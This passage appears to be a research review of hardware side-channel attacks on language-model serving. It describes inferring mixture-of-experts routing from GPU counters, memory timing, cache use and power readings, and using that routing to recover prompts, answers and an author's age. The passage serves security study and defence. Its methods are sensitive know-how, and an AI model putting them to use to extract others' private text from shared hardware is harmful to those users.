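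Batching is harder to average out, because the number of requests that a server processes together changes with demand. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026) found in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* that speculative decoding often saves less time as the load rises, which probably makes correct drafts harder to detect from timing. When Wei and colleagues simulated a heavy load, the accuracy of their timing classifier fell from 14.4% to 6.4%. To get around this, they used packet sizes, which the simulated load did not affect.

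Other programs on the same hardware can also produce the signal, since a third program that used the matrix unit would keep it awake whatever the model was doing. Fu and colleagues excluded this interference by running one request at a time with no third user on their part of the GPU. As a control, they ran the same timing program on a second GPU, where it detected no activity. The measurement also slowed the agent, raising its typical running time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. With longer pauses between measurements, the running time rose only to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

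A change in clock speed affects every reading taken while it lasts. If the clock slowed by a third, an early exit in the example above would take 9 milliseconds instead of 6, and half of the early exits would fall on the wrong side of the threshold, no matter how many readings the observer averaged. The GPU experiments showed that the numbers being processed can change the clock speed. Kalyanapu and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the clock. Fu and colleagues ran their tasks in random order so that a gradual change would not affect one rule more than another. In their 24-task experiment, the average difference between the rules was 82.6 milliseconds, and it was still 80.9 milliseconds after they removed any steady trend over time.

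Operators also change their software. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. Accuracy stayed high on the Claude models and declined gradually on GPT-4. Accuracy on GPT-3.5 stayed high for weeks and then dropped suddenly to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

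## Inferring which experts ran from GPU performance counters

Timing can show how much work a model's experts did, but not which of several equal-sized experts did it. In *MoEcho*, Ding and colleagues provide the clearest case of using hardware signals to identify a network's active components, down to individual experts. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V2 Lite, whose router chooses 6 of 64 experts for every token in each of 26 layers, so an observer has 1,664 experts to tell apart.

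Inferring which experts ran on a GPU required two signals. A performance counter revealed the expert load while the model read a prompt, and the speed of memory accesses revealed the set of chosen experts while the model wrote an answer.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

To run an MoE layer, DeepSeek's code counts how many tokens the router has sent to each expert, then loops through the experts in order. It skips any expert without tokens and runs each of the others once, on all its tokens together.

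For a prompt of N tokens, an observer can therefore learn at most the load of each expert,

L_i = Σ S_(i,t), for t from 1 to N,

where S_(i,t) is 1 if the router chose expert i for token t, and 0 otherwise. The sum hides which token went where. Take a layer with four experts that uses two per token, and a prompt of two tokens. If the first token goes to experts 1 and 2 and the second to experts 3 and 4, every expert has a load of one. The loads are the same if the first token goes to experts 1 and 3 and the second to experts 2 and 4.

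When the model writes an answer one token at a time, each chosen expert has a load of one and the rest have zero, so a list of the experts that ran is also a list of the router's choices for that token. Ding and colleagues call this list the expert sequence, but it doesn't rank the experts. It also omits the weights g_i that the layer uses to add up the experts' outputs, so an expert with a weight of 0.6 looks the same as one with a weight of 0.02.

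### Does the routing differ between texts?

Before measuring any hardware signal, Ding and colleagues recorded the routing in software to see whether it depended on the text. Routing is easy to record with access to the program. *ProfInfer* (2026), for example, describes a small probe that reads the chosen experts' ID numbers from memory while a model runs.

They wrote 100 prompts about each of several illnesses and compared the average load of each expert, using the same test of means and threshold of 4.5 that Horvath and colleagues applied to radio traces. The average load differed for 353 of the 1,664 experts (21%) between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but for only 85 (5%) between liver cancer and colon cancer. Single tokens in the answers showed a similar pattern. The experts chosen for "I" and for a semicolon differed in 333 cases, compared with 87 for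 the digits 1 and 2.

Chance can't explain these numbers, because 1,664 tests with a false-alarm rate of 7 in a million would produce about 0.01 false alarms. Ding and colleagues conclude that texts with similar meanings use similar experts, which is plausible, but they base this on only two pairs of illnesses and two pairs of tokens. As with the radio traces, a difference between averages doesn't mean that one prompt is enough to reveal the illness.

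### What the hardware signals measure

Each expert applies its activation function once per pass, and the GPU starts threads in proportion to the number of tokens the expert processes. NVIDIA's profiling software reports the thread count for each operation. This counter is much closer to a log of the computation than to a physical trace such as power, so its near-perfect match with the true load is expected.

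However, the thread count doesn't identify the expert. The loop skips experts without tokens, so loads of 3, 0 and 5 would produce the same two counts as loads of 3, 5 and 0. The counter is even less useful while the model writes an answer, because it shows six experts with one token each regardless of which six ran.

For the model's answers, Ding and colleagues used the experts' locations in memory. A GPU keeps a small table of the memory regions it has used recently, called a translation lookaside buffer, and it reaches those regions faster than others. Each expert's weights have a fixed place in memory, so an observer can find out which experts the model has just used by timing accesses to these places. This works for experts of equal size, unlike the wake-up delay that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured.

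They also ran the model on a CPU. There, they inferred the load from how long each expert ran, which they could see in the changing use of the processor's cache, and the set of chosen experts from which parts of the model the computer had recently brought into memory. The match with the recorded activity was as follows:

| Inferred activity | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Expert load (correlation with the recorded load) | 0.993, from the thread counter | 0.901, from cache use |
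| Experts chosen for a token in the answer (correctly identified) | 94.3%, from memory timing | 99.2%, from memory timing |

Some of the method's errors come from how the GPU divides its memory. One entry in the table of recent regions covers parts of two neighbouring experts, so an expert can look active because both its neighbours are. In one example, the router chose experts 3, 35, 38, 60, 62 and 63, and the method wrongly added expert 61. Ding and colleagues attribute an error rate of 3.4% to this overlap.

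They describe the 94.3% as the percentage of activated experts correctly identified, but it is unclear how they counted experts that the method wrongly added. In each layer, 58 of the 64 experts are inactive for any given token, so a false-alarm rate of only 3% would add one or two wrong experts to each list of six.

Small error rates also compound over a whole token. A token's full trace contains 156 choices, six in each of 26 layers. If the method identified each choice correctly 94.3% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all 156 right for only about one token in 9,500. At 99.2%, it would do so for 29% of tokens. To be useful, a method that reads text from these traces therefore has to tolerate errors.

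### From traces to prompts and answers

*MoEcho* is best known for its success rates of 99.8% for prompts and 92.8% for answers. These rates measure how often a classifier inferred the right text from a trace, not how accurately the hardware signal reproduced the trace.

| What the classifier inferred | From recorded activity | From GPU signals | From CPU signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illness named in a prompt | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
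| The tokens of an answer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 92.8% |

The 92.8% is a CPU result, and the corresponding figure for the GPU is about ten percentage points lower.

The result for prompts covers only a narrow task. The classifier had to pick one of 116 illnesses, and the prompts were short texts with the patient's details filled into fixed templates used in training. The task was easy enough that the less accurate CPU signal did as well as the GPU counter. When the prompts were short but freely worded, the classifier found the right illness 56.5% of the time, even with perfectly recorded loads, which is still far better than the 0.9% expected from guessing.

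Ding and colleagues also tested TinyMixtral, a small model with four experts per layer, two of which run for each token. With short, freely worded prompts, they identified the illness from the recorded loads only 9.5% of the time. A model with few, large experts has fewer ways to route a token, so its routing reveals less about the prompt.

The classifier recovered answers more accurately when it had been trained on similar text. After training on answers to medical questions, it recovered 67.8% of the tokens in a set of general answers. After training on general, medical and financial answers together, it recovered 92.6%. Many of its mistakes were close in meaning to the original, such as "home" for "house". Others changed a fact, such as 1989 for 1999 in an answer about the history of NVIDIA.

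They also tried images, using recorded loads from a model that processes both pictures and text. When the model processed a photograph of one of 300 celebrities, a classifier correctly identified the person from the loads 25% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

### The conditions behind these results

All of these measurements came from one single-GPU machine on which the observer could run a program. Reading the GPU counter requires access to NVIDIA's profiling software, which did not need administrator rights on this machine. The CPU signals require the observer's program to run on the same processor core as the model. The memory signals also require the observer and the model to share a copy of the software library.

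The observer has to know which model is running and to have profiled it. Profiling requires only software recordings and no hardware signal. Ding and colleagues profiled ten thousand prompts in about an hour, and the general answers, with almost three million tokens, in 75 hours.

Other users running the same model at the same time can disturb the memory signals, because their experts also look recently used. With one competing program, accuracy on the GPU fell from 94.3% to 85.1%, and with three it fell to 68.3%. On the CPU it fell from 99.2% to 81.4%. A fourth program made little difference, because the hardware could run only three at once. Ding and colleagues expect the thread counter to be unaffected, because the profiling software labels every operation with its program, but they tested only the memory signals with competing programs.

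The measurements slowed the model by 1.2% to 7.9%, with the GPU counter slowing it the most. By comparison, the observer's program in the timing experiment by Fu and colleagues tripled the running time.

### Programs that combine the experts

The thread counter works because DeepSeek's code runs the experts one after another. Fused kernels, like those Fu and colleagues profiled, combine the selected experts into a fixed sequence of operations, so they don't produce a separate thread count for each expert.

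Even when a GPU runs a fixed list of operations, the amount of work can vary because it has to fetch the weights of every expert it uses. *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (2026) compares a fused model's energy use under normal routing and when the tokens processed together share more of their experts. A linear fit suggests that 58% of the energy scales with the number of experts used when the GPU processes 64 tokens at once, and 49% when it processes 16. The fit may not describe the relation well, and knowing how many experts ran is much less informative than knowing which ones. But the result gives some reason to look for routing differences in a whole GPU's power use, as *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) does.

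Fusion may affect the memory signal less than the thread counter, because the memory signal depends on which weights the GPU reads and not on how the program starts its operations. Ding and colleagues tested only the version that runs experts in a loop, so this is a guess.

### Many users at once

A busy server processes tokens from many requests together. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) explains that each step then runs every expert chosen for at least one token in the batch. This removes the advantage of watching a model write, because the observer sees the combined choices for all users' tokens, much as with a prompt, even though each answer still grows by one token at a time.

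The number of experts in use rises quickly with the size of the batch. If the router chose k of m experts at random for each token, a particular expert would be left out by one token with probability 1 − k/m, and by all B tokens in a batch with probability (1 − k/m)^B. The expected number of experts in use is therefore

m × [1 − (1 − k/m)^B].

For a model with 128 experts that uses 8 per token, this gives:

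| Tokens in the batch | Experts expected to run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 29 |
| 16 | 82 |
| 64 | 126 |

*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) also gives a figure of 82 active experts for 16 tokens. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, so the number rises more slowly than the formula predicts, but measurements in *SlimWise* (2026) show that it still approaches the total number of experts as batches grow. *XShare* (2026) reports that 60% to 95% of experts are active when servers use batching and speculative decoding.

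When 126 of 128 experts run at every step, an observer can learn almost nothing about the text from a list of the experts that ran. The experts' loads still vary, but no single user has much effect on them. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the example of 8,192 tokens processed together by a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token. The average expert then processes 256 tokens, and one user's token adds one to the load of each of eight experts. An observer would have to know the routing of the other 8,191 tokens to isolate that one.

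### Experts spread over many GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, and what an observer can infer depends on how the operator divides them. *RaMP* (2026) describes two common ways. In one, tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every expert. All the GPUs work on each chosen expert together, so knowing which GPU is busy doesn't help identify the expert.

In expert parallelism, each GPU holds a few whole experts, so each expert's work happens on a particular GPU. The GPUs send each other tokens before and after every MoE layer. In *Communicate the Change* (2026), the busiest GPU carried about 2.2 times the average load with real text and about 5 times with random tokens, so the division of work between GPUs depends on the input. Each of the 32 GPUs in that system held four experts per layer, so a reading from one GPU would point to a group of four experts rather than a single one.

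Traffic between GPUs is another possible signal. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) notes that the amounts of data GPUs exchange depend on the routing. Total running time is less informative. According to *GEM* (2026), all the GPUs wait at each layer for the slowest one, so the time reflects the GPU that finished last, not how the others shared the work.

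Ding and colleagues suggest spreading experts over several devices as a possible defence, but warn that communication between devices may also leak information. They leave multi-GPU systems for future work.

### Software that skips single units

Software can also expose the activity of individual units. Some programs save time by not fetching the weights of units with zero activation, so their memory accesses depend on which units are active.

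*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied a program of this kind, PowerInfer, on a CPU. PowerInfer ran in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The owner can still observe which pages of memory (blocks of 4,096 bytes) the program uses. In Llama 2 7B, each unit's weights fill two pages, so observing pages was precise enough to identify single units.

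The meaning of such a signal depends on the model. With ReLU, a skipped unit has an activation of exactly zero. Llama 2 uses a smoother function that rarely gives exact zeros, so Jo and colleagues had the program treat the smallest half of the activations in each layer as zero. An access to a unit's weights then shows that its activation was in the larger half. This is one of the few cases where evidence that something ran is also evidence of how strongly a unit was activated, but only because the software compared the activations with a threshold. The signal doesn't show whether an activation was just above the threshold or far above it.

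Jo and colleagues recovered prompts and answers by monitoring only 100 units in the first layer, less than 0.03% of the units in all the feed-forward blocks. Using a copy of the model, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, worked out which of the 100 units each token would activate, and chose the most probable one that matched the observation. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap on which identical texts score 1. The recovery depended partly on the ranking, which let them choose between tokens that activate the same units.

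### How much information a routing trace holds

In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied how much someone could learn about a text from a perfect list of the experts that ran for each token. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for each token. They recorded the routing in software and did not measure any physical signal.

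They first calculated an upper limit. The order of the four experts doesn't matter, so the number of possible choices in one layer is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 35,960 choices were equally likely, learning which one the router made would provide log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers, that makes

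24 × 15.1 ≈ 363 bits per token.

The actual amount is lower because the router prefers some combinations of experts. Nuriyev and Kulp counted how often each set S occurred in each layer and calculated the layer's entropy, or average uncertainty,

H = −Σ p(S) log₂ p(S),

where p(S) is the share of tokens for which the router chose that set. The entropies of the 24 layers added up to 206 bits. This is an average of 8.6 bits per layer, about as much uncertainty as in a choice among 380 equally likely sets.

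Even 206 bits is an upper limit, because adding the entropies treats the layers as independent. If one layer's choice completely determined the next layer's, the next layer would add no information, but the sum would still include its full entropy. Nuriyev and Kulp found that the choices in layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information.

Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits, and a routing trace could in principle hold many times that. But much of the trace's information may be about the surrounding text rather than the token itself, because the router's choices depend on both.

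The same calculation helps to explain why Ding and colleagues learned so little from TinyMixtral. The model chooses two of four experts in each of 12 layers. Each choice has six possible outcomes, so the choices carry at most 31 bits per token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite chooses 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers, which raises the limit to about 680 bits per token.

### Recovering text from recorded traces

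Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token pieces, and trained two networks to reconstruct the text from the routing. They tested both on 10 million other tokens to measure how much of the text the networks could recover in practice.

A small network given one token's trace at a time identified the right token 63.1% of the time. A transformer given the traces of all 32 tokens together was right 91.2% of the time, and the right token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time. The transformer could use neighbouring traces to distinguish tokens with similar routing, so some of its accuracy comes from having learned which words tend to appear together. This should help least with unpredictable text such as passwords. The web text contained some of this, but accuracy averaged over all tokens is little guide to how well the method recovers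 it.

The 63.1% is well below the 93.6% that Ding and colleagues reached with an even simpler classifier that also treated each token separately, but the tasks were different. Their classifier recovered the model's own answers, which are probably more uniform than web text, and chose from fewer than 40,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V2 Lite also has more possible routings per token.

Nuriyev and Kulp's 91.2% accuracy comes from routing recorded in software, not from a hardware measurement. They recorded it while the model was reading, as it does with a prompt. Software can save each token's experts at that stage, but the GPU counter that Ding and colleagues used would show only the loads. Someone measuring hardware would have to wait for the model to write, or find a signal that separates the tokens of a prompt.

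Nuriyev and Kulp also used the routing from all 24 layers, and trained and tested their networks on traces from the same model. They did not test longer texts systematically or measure how much text they could recover from only some of the layers.

Recovering the text also doesn't show what the experts did with it. The network that recovers the text only has to learn which choices of experts go with which words, and those associations may not explain an expert's function. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, replacing the experts chosen for a token often barely changed the model's prediction. The routing trace could still identify the token in those cases.

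### When the trace contains errors

Since a hardware signal never gives a perfect trace, Nuriyev and Kulp also tested damaged ones. They replaced a fraction of the recorded choices, picked independently, with random experts. They recovered fewer tokens as they replaced more choices, but recovery remained possible. This is expected because the traces contain much redundant information. A token's trace in gpt-oss-20b contains 96 choices, so if 10% of them are replaced, about 86 are still correct.

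*MoEcho* shows how errors in identifying experts from actual hardware signals reduce token recovery. With recorded traces, Ding and colleagues recovered 93.6% of the tokens in the general answers. Using the CPU signal, they identified 99.2% of the experts correctly, and recovery fell by 0.8 percentage points. Using the GPU signal, they identified 94.3%, and recovery fell by 11.1 points. Their classifier treated each token separately, so recovery might fall less with one that also used neighbouring tokens, like Nuriyev and Kulp's transformer.

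Hardware errors also differ from random replacements. On the GPU, an expert between two active ones tends to look active every time, and another user's program adds experts to the list without removing any. A classifier trained on hardware traces could learn to correct the first kind of error because it is regular, but Ding and colleagues trained theirs only on recorded activity. Errors caused by other users are harder to learn because they depend on what those users are doing. With three competing programs, inference from the GPU's memory signal misidentified nearly a third of the experts, whereas misidentifying 5.7% had already caused an 11-point drop.

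## Inferring differences in expert routing from the power of a whole GPU

A GPU's built-in power sensor is too slow to show a single expert running, but it can register when a long calculation ends. An MoE model takes longer when it runs more experts, and if the GPU repeats the same calculation for half a minute, the extra time accumulates enough for the sensor to detect.

Weimin Fu, Shikun Liu and colleagues relied on this in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, a preprint from November 2026. They used an A100's power readings to estimate how much routing after one text differed from routing after another, and predicted the age of a text's author from these estimates. The model processed the same tokens in every run, and only its memory of earlier text differed.

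### Recurrent state

An attention block stores a key and a value for every token, so its KV cache grows with the text. Many recent models are hybrids, which replace most attention blocks with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size array of numbers, the recurrent state, and updates it with every token. In a simplified form, the update is

S_new = a × S_old + k vᵀ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives, and k vᵀ is an array computed from the new token. If a were always 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about a third of its original size after ten more tokens, and the contributions of those ten would be mixed in with it. The state is the same size after 10,000 tokens as after ten, so it can't hold a separate record of each one.

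In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two hybrid models read a text, then deleted one of their two kinds of memory, the KV cache or the recurrent state, before asking a question. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items from the text with only the KV cache, and none with only the recurrent state. On instructions to answer in a particular language, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state, but almost never followed the instruction with only the KV cache.

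Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in an unusual condition, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text in the language requested in the second.

The recurrent state seems to preserve the general character of a text better than its details. Given a list with words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often wrongly answered that "sleep" had been on it. Such a memory could well carry traces of an author's age, even if the author never mentioned it.

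Weimin Fu and colleagues first looked for such traces in software. They read 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B, a small hybrid model, after it processed comments by 300 fictional authors. From these numbers, a simple statistical model predicted the authors' ages with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age.

They also tested whether the recurrent state contributes to the model's decisions. They took pairs of conversations that differed in a private instruction and replaced one conversation's state with the other's, leaving the KV cache unchanged. In all 384 comparisons, the model's scores moved towards the response that the other conversation's instruction called for. This is direct evidence that the state contributes, though a change in scores doesn't always change the answer.

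### Why the same token can go to different experts

The GPU experiment used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a hybrid MoE model from IBM. According to IBM, it has 36 recurrent layers and 4 attention layers. Each of the 40 layers has a set of experts, from which the router picks six per token. IBM lists 64 experts for a preview version of the model.

A recurrent layer reads its state and adds the result to the token's vector, so the router's scores depend partly on earlier text. Suppose only the six highest-scoring experts run, and experts 6 and 7 rank sixth and seventh with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. If different earlier text lowers expert 6's score by 0.1 and raises expert 7's by 0.1, expert 7 runs instead of expert 6, even though the token is the same.

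To measure such changes, Weimin Fu and colleagues had the model process 16 sequences together, each with the same eight new tokens. Fifteen had identical memories, left by a public reference text, so they used the same experts at every step. The sixteenth, the target, had the recurrent state left by a fictional author's comments. Its KV cache came from a public text, so only the recurrent state could make a difference.

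In one layer, for one token, the choices might look like this:

| | Experts chosen | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 reference sequences | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Target | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Whole batch | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9 |

Like DeepSeek's code, the software groups the tokens by expert. Here the target joins the existing groups for experts 4, 5 and 6, and creates extra groups for experts 7, 8 and 9.

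Each such run had a matching sham run, in which another copy of the reference took the target's place. All 16 sequences then use the same six experts, so the sham run always has

40 layers × 8 tokens × 6 experts = 1,920 groups.

The target run has 1,920 + Z groups, where Z is the total number of extra groups:

Z = Σ |R \ A|, summed over the 40 layers and 8 tokens.

R is the set of experts chosen for the target, A is the set chosen for the reference, and |R \ A| is the number of experts in R that are not in A. The example above would add 3 to the total. Weimin Fu and colleagues call Z the routing work.

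In a trial with 32 targets, Z ranged from 209 to 465. The router makes 1,920 choices for each target, so the earlier text, through the recurrent state, changed 11% to 24% of them. If the released model also has 64 experts, Z would have been about 1,740 had the target's choices been unrelated to the reference's. The new tokens therefore still determined most of the routing.

### Why extra experts take extra time

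The target and sham runs process the same number of tokens, and every token uses six experts in both, so the two runs perform the same number of multiplications. Their running times differ because the GPU has to fetch the weights of more experts in the target run.

*Opportunistic Expert Activation* gives a simple formula for this. An expert that processes n tokens takes b + a × n, where b is the time to fetch its weights and a is the time to process one token. An expert without tokens takes no time. For a whole layer, this adds up to

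time = b × (number of different experts) + a × (number of tokens) × (experts per token).

With 16 tokens and six experts per token, the last part is 96a in both runs. In the example, the sham run takes 6b + 96a and the target run takes 9b + 96a, so the difference is 3b, the time to fetch three more experts. Over the whole run, the difference would be b × Z.

This is a simplification, but measurements on other models support it. In *BASE*, Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026) limited how many different experts three MoE models could use at each step. Between 4 and 32 experts, the time per step was almost linear in the number of experts, with an R² of at least 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit).

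The extra experts may have little effect on the level of power. *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* reports that using fewer experts reduced energy per token by 12% with 16 tokens in a batch and 18% with 64. The average power of the two GPUs stayed between 365 and 386 watts, so most of the saving came from finishing sooner. This suggests that an observer could learn more from when the power drops than from how high it is.

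### Finding the end of the work

The delay from one run of eight tokens is too short for the A100's sensor to measure, so in an independent trial of the method, Weimin Fu and colleagues repeated each run 32 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same memory. The extra experts delayed the end of the work by an average of 1.09 seconds, or about 34 milliseconds per repetition. The whole series took roughly 30 seconds, so using 11–24% more expert groups lengthened it by only about 3–4%, evidently because much of the running time went into work that was the same in both runs.

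They read the sensor every 20 milliseconds, but Yang and colleagues found that an A100 updates its power value only about every 100 milliseconds, so most readings repeated the previous one. A delay of 34 milliseconds could easily fall between two updates, while a delay of 1.09 seconds spans about ten. The sensor also measures only part of each interval, but this matters little because power stays high until the work ends and low afterwards.

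To find the drop, they tried dividing the readings into an earlier and a later part at every possible point. For each division, they calculated

Σ (p_i − m₁)² + Σ (p_i − m₂)²,

where p_i is a power reading, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the earlier and later parts. The best division gives the smallest total. Take the readings 100, 102, 98, 60, 62 and 58 watts. Dividing them after the third gives a total of 16, while dividing them after the second gives about 1,093, because 98 then has to share an average with 60, 62 and 58. The method uses only the time of the drop, not the power level on either side.

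They then subtracted the time found in the sham run from the time found in the target run. If a target run ended after 31.4 seconds and its sham after 30.3, the delay would be 1.1 seconds. If a change in the GPU's temperature had slowed both runs by half a second, the times would be 31.9 and 30.8 seconds, but the delay would still be 1.1 seconds.

### From a delay to a distance between routes

The delay gives an estimate of the number of routing choices that differ between the target and one reference text. Weimin Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure with four reference texts and used the four differences as distances for each author. Very different routings can have the same four distances because routing can vary in many dimensions.

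To convert the delays into distances, they measured the delays for 24 other authors whose distances they already knew from software, and fitted a straight line for each reference text. They had recorded the software distances with each text running on its own, whereas the power measurements came from mixed batches, in which the routing can differ slightly. The two still had a correlation of 0.99.

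The table gives the strength of each link as a rank correlation, which is 1 if both quantities rank the cases in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It covers the independent trial and two later tests. In the state-only test, only the target's recurrent state came from private text. In the full-memory test, the KV cache did too.

| Relationship | Independent trial | State-only test | Full-memory test |
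|---|---|---|---|
| Routing work and extra running time | 0.86 | Not stated | 0.98 |
| Running time and time of the power drop | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Routing work and delay in the power drop | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Estimated and recorded distance, by reference text | Not stated | 0.69–0.89 | Not stated |

In the independent trial, the link from routing work to the delay was weaker than either of the steps leading to it, probably because the delay is a small difference between two uncertain times. The estimated end time of a run was off by 0.31 seconds on average, which is small compared with 30 seconds but not with a delay of 1.09 seconds.

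Sham runs also served as a control. In the independent trial, the time of the power drop in the sham runs correlated at only 0.04 with the targets' routing work. A signal produced by something unrelated to the target, such as the order of the runs, should have appeared in the shams too.

The comparison with a sham shows that the private state caused the delay, but not how. The state could have acted by changing the routing, but it also changes the numbers being processed, which can affect a GPU's clock speed. Routing is a much better explanation because Z is closely related to running time. Weimin Fu and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would keep the private state but force the target to use the reference's experts. If routing is responsible, the delay should then disappear.

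### Predicting an author's age

The fictional authors came from SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 comments that language models wrote while playing 300 invented people, each with a given age, occupation and other traits. Humans checked the labels. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) used the collection to study how well language models can guess personal details.

Weimin Fu and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate age from the four distances recorded in software. They then tested it on 60 authors who had played no part in training or calibration. Each author required a target run and a sham run for each of the four reference texts. At 40 seconds per run, this took

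4 × 2 × 40 = 320 seconds per person.

With the 24 calibration authors, the measurements took almost seven and a half hours. The average errors in the state-only test were:

| Basis for the prediction | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Distances recorded in software | 7.56 |
| Distances estimated from power | 7.78 |
| Median age of the training authors, guessed for everyone | 11.33 |
| Sham runs only | 11.35 |

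The power measurement lost very little of the information in the recorded distances. The recorded distances improved on guessing the median by 3.77 years, and the distances from power by 3.56 years. The sham did no better than guessing the median, as expected if the signal came from the private state.

The researchers tested whether the improvement could be due to chance by comparing the two errors for each author. If the power readings were useless, they would be as likely to make a prediction worse as better. The researchers therefore randomly flipped the signs of the 60 differences to see how often chance would produce so large an average improvement. The p-value was 0.00004. The 95% interval for the improvement was 2.04 to 5.03 years, but it reflects only differences between authors, and repeating the calibration on another day could add more variation.

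With an average error of 7.78 years, the method could often tell a student from a pensioner, but not a 30-year-old from a 37-year-old. Before measuring any power, the researchers already knew how well the software distances predicted the ages of these 60 authors. The test is therefore better evidence that power preserves routing information than that routing predicts age in general.

Real users might be easier or harder to tell apart. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that SynthPAI leaves out explicit clues to personal details, which should make prediction harder for its synthetic authors. But its comments are much shorter than those of real Reddit users, and a language model imitating 60-year-olds may write more uniformly than real 60-year-olds do.

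### Keeping the whole memory

In the state-only test, the researchers built the target's memory so that only its recurrent part was private. In the full-memory test, which they call the natural-session test, the model read 256 tokens for each author and kept everything it had stored, both the KV cache and the recurrent state, as a real service would.

The test also had one ordinary user account do both of the observer's tasks, sending the public tokens and reading the GPU's power. The account could not see the private text, the model's answers or its internal activity. The model ran in a separate partition of the GPU with its own share of memory and processing units. The partition did not hide the model's power use, because NVML reports the power of the whole card. Weimin Fu and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommended switching off such readings on partitioned GPUs after *Energon* used them.

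The average error rose to 9.64 years, compared with 8.32 years from recorded distances, 11.02 from sham runs and 11.33 from guessing the median. Power preserved only a little over half of the improvement from the recorded distances, compared with 94% in the state-only test. The p-value was 0.0245 in a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility of an improvement. A two-sided test would give roughly twice that, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also used the same 60 authors, so it does not show that the result holds for new people.

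The weaker result is puzzling because power followed the routing work more closely here than in the state-only test. The loss may have occurred in converting delays into distances. The predictor had learned from texts processed on their own, and routing in a mixed batch may have differed more from the routing it had learned from when the whole memory was private. The paper gives no figure that would settle this.

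The full-memory test also can't show which part of the memory changed the routing. The state-only test isolates the effect of the recurrent state, but under more artificial conditions.

### Fixed work with different values

On the GPU, the private state changed the amount of work. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the amount of work fixed and tested whether the values alone could reveal anything. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can configure for a particular task, and measured its power directly.

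The FPGA carried out one small step of Qwen3.5-2B, the reading of a recurrent state. The state in this step is an array of 128 rows and 128 columns. Each output is a sum of 128 products,

o_r = Σ c_i S_(i,r),

where S_(i,r) is the number in row i and column r of the state, and the coefficients c_i determine how much each row counts. The circuit always performed the same multiplications in the same order and at the same speed. No expert was skipped or added, so only the switching of bits could make the power differ between people.

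The text in this experiment gave each fictional person two private facts, a "condition" and a "vault word", with four possibilities for each. A classifier trained on other people was used to identify both facts from the power traces of 64 people. Random guessing would be right about each fact for about 16 people, and about both for about 4.

The first version had a flaw in its control. The sham runs gave the multiplier a public state, but kept coefficients that came from the private text, and the private state still passed through another part of the circuit. The researchers therefore added a second version, with the same coefficients for everyone and no private data at all in the sham runs. The numbers of people identified correctly were:

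| Fact | Private coefficients, real runs | Private coefficients, sham runs | Shared coefficients, real runs | Shared coefficients, sham runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 51 | 11 | 51 | 18 |
| Vault word | 49 | 25 | 42 | 15 |
| Both | 40 | 5 | 34 | 5 |

With private coefficients, the classifier identified 25 vault words from the sham runs. Chance would produce a result that high only about 1% of the time, so the sham runs probably leaked some private information. With shared coefficients, the sham results were close to chance, while the real results remained far above it. This is good evidence that the values in the recurrent state affected the power.

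The results for real runs come from subtracting the sham trace from the real one. An outsider might not have a sham trace, but the subtraction made little difference. From the real traces alone, the classifier identified 49 conditions and 42 vault words in the version with shared coefficients.

The classifier could identify a vault word from the recurrent state, even though Afendulev and colleagues found that a model couldn't look up facts using only its recurrent state. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The classifier was trained only to identify the word and had just four options, whereas the model had to produce the right answer with the reading mechanism it had learned. A network's memory can therefore contain information that the network can't use to look up facts.

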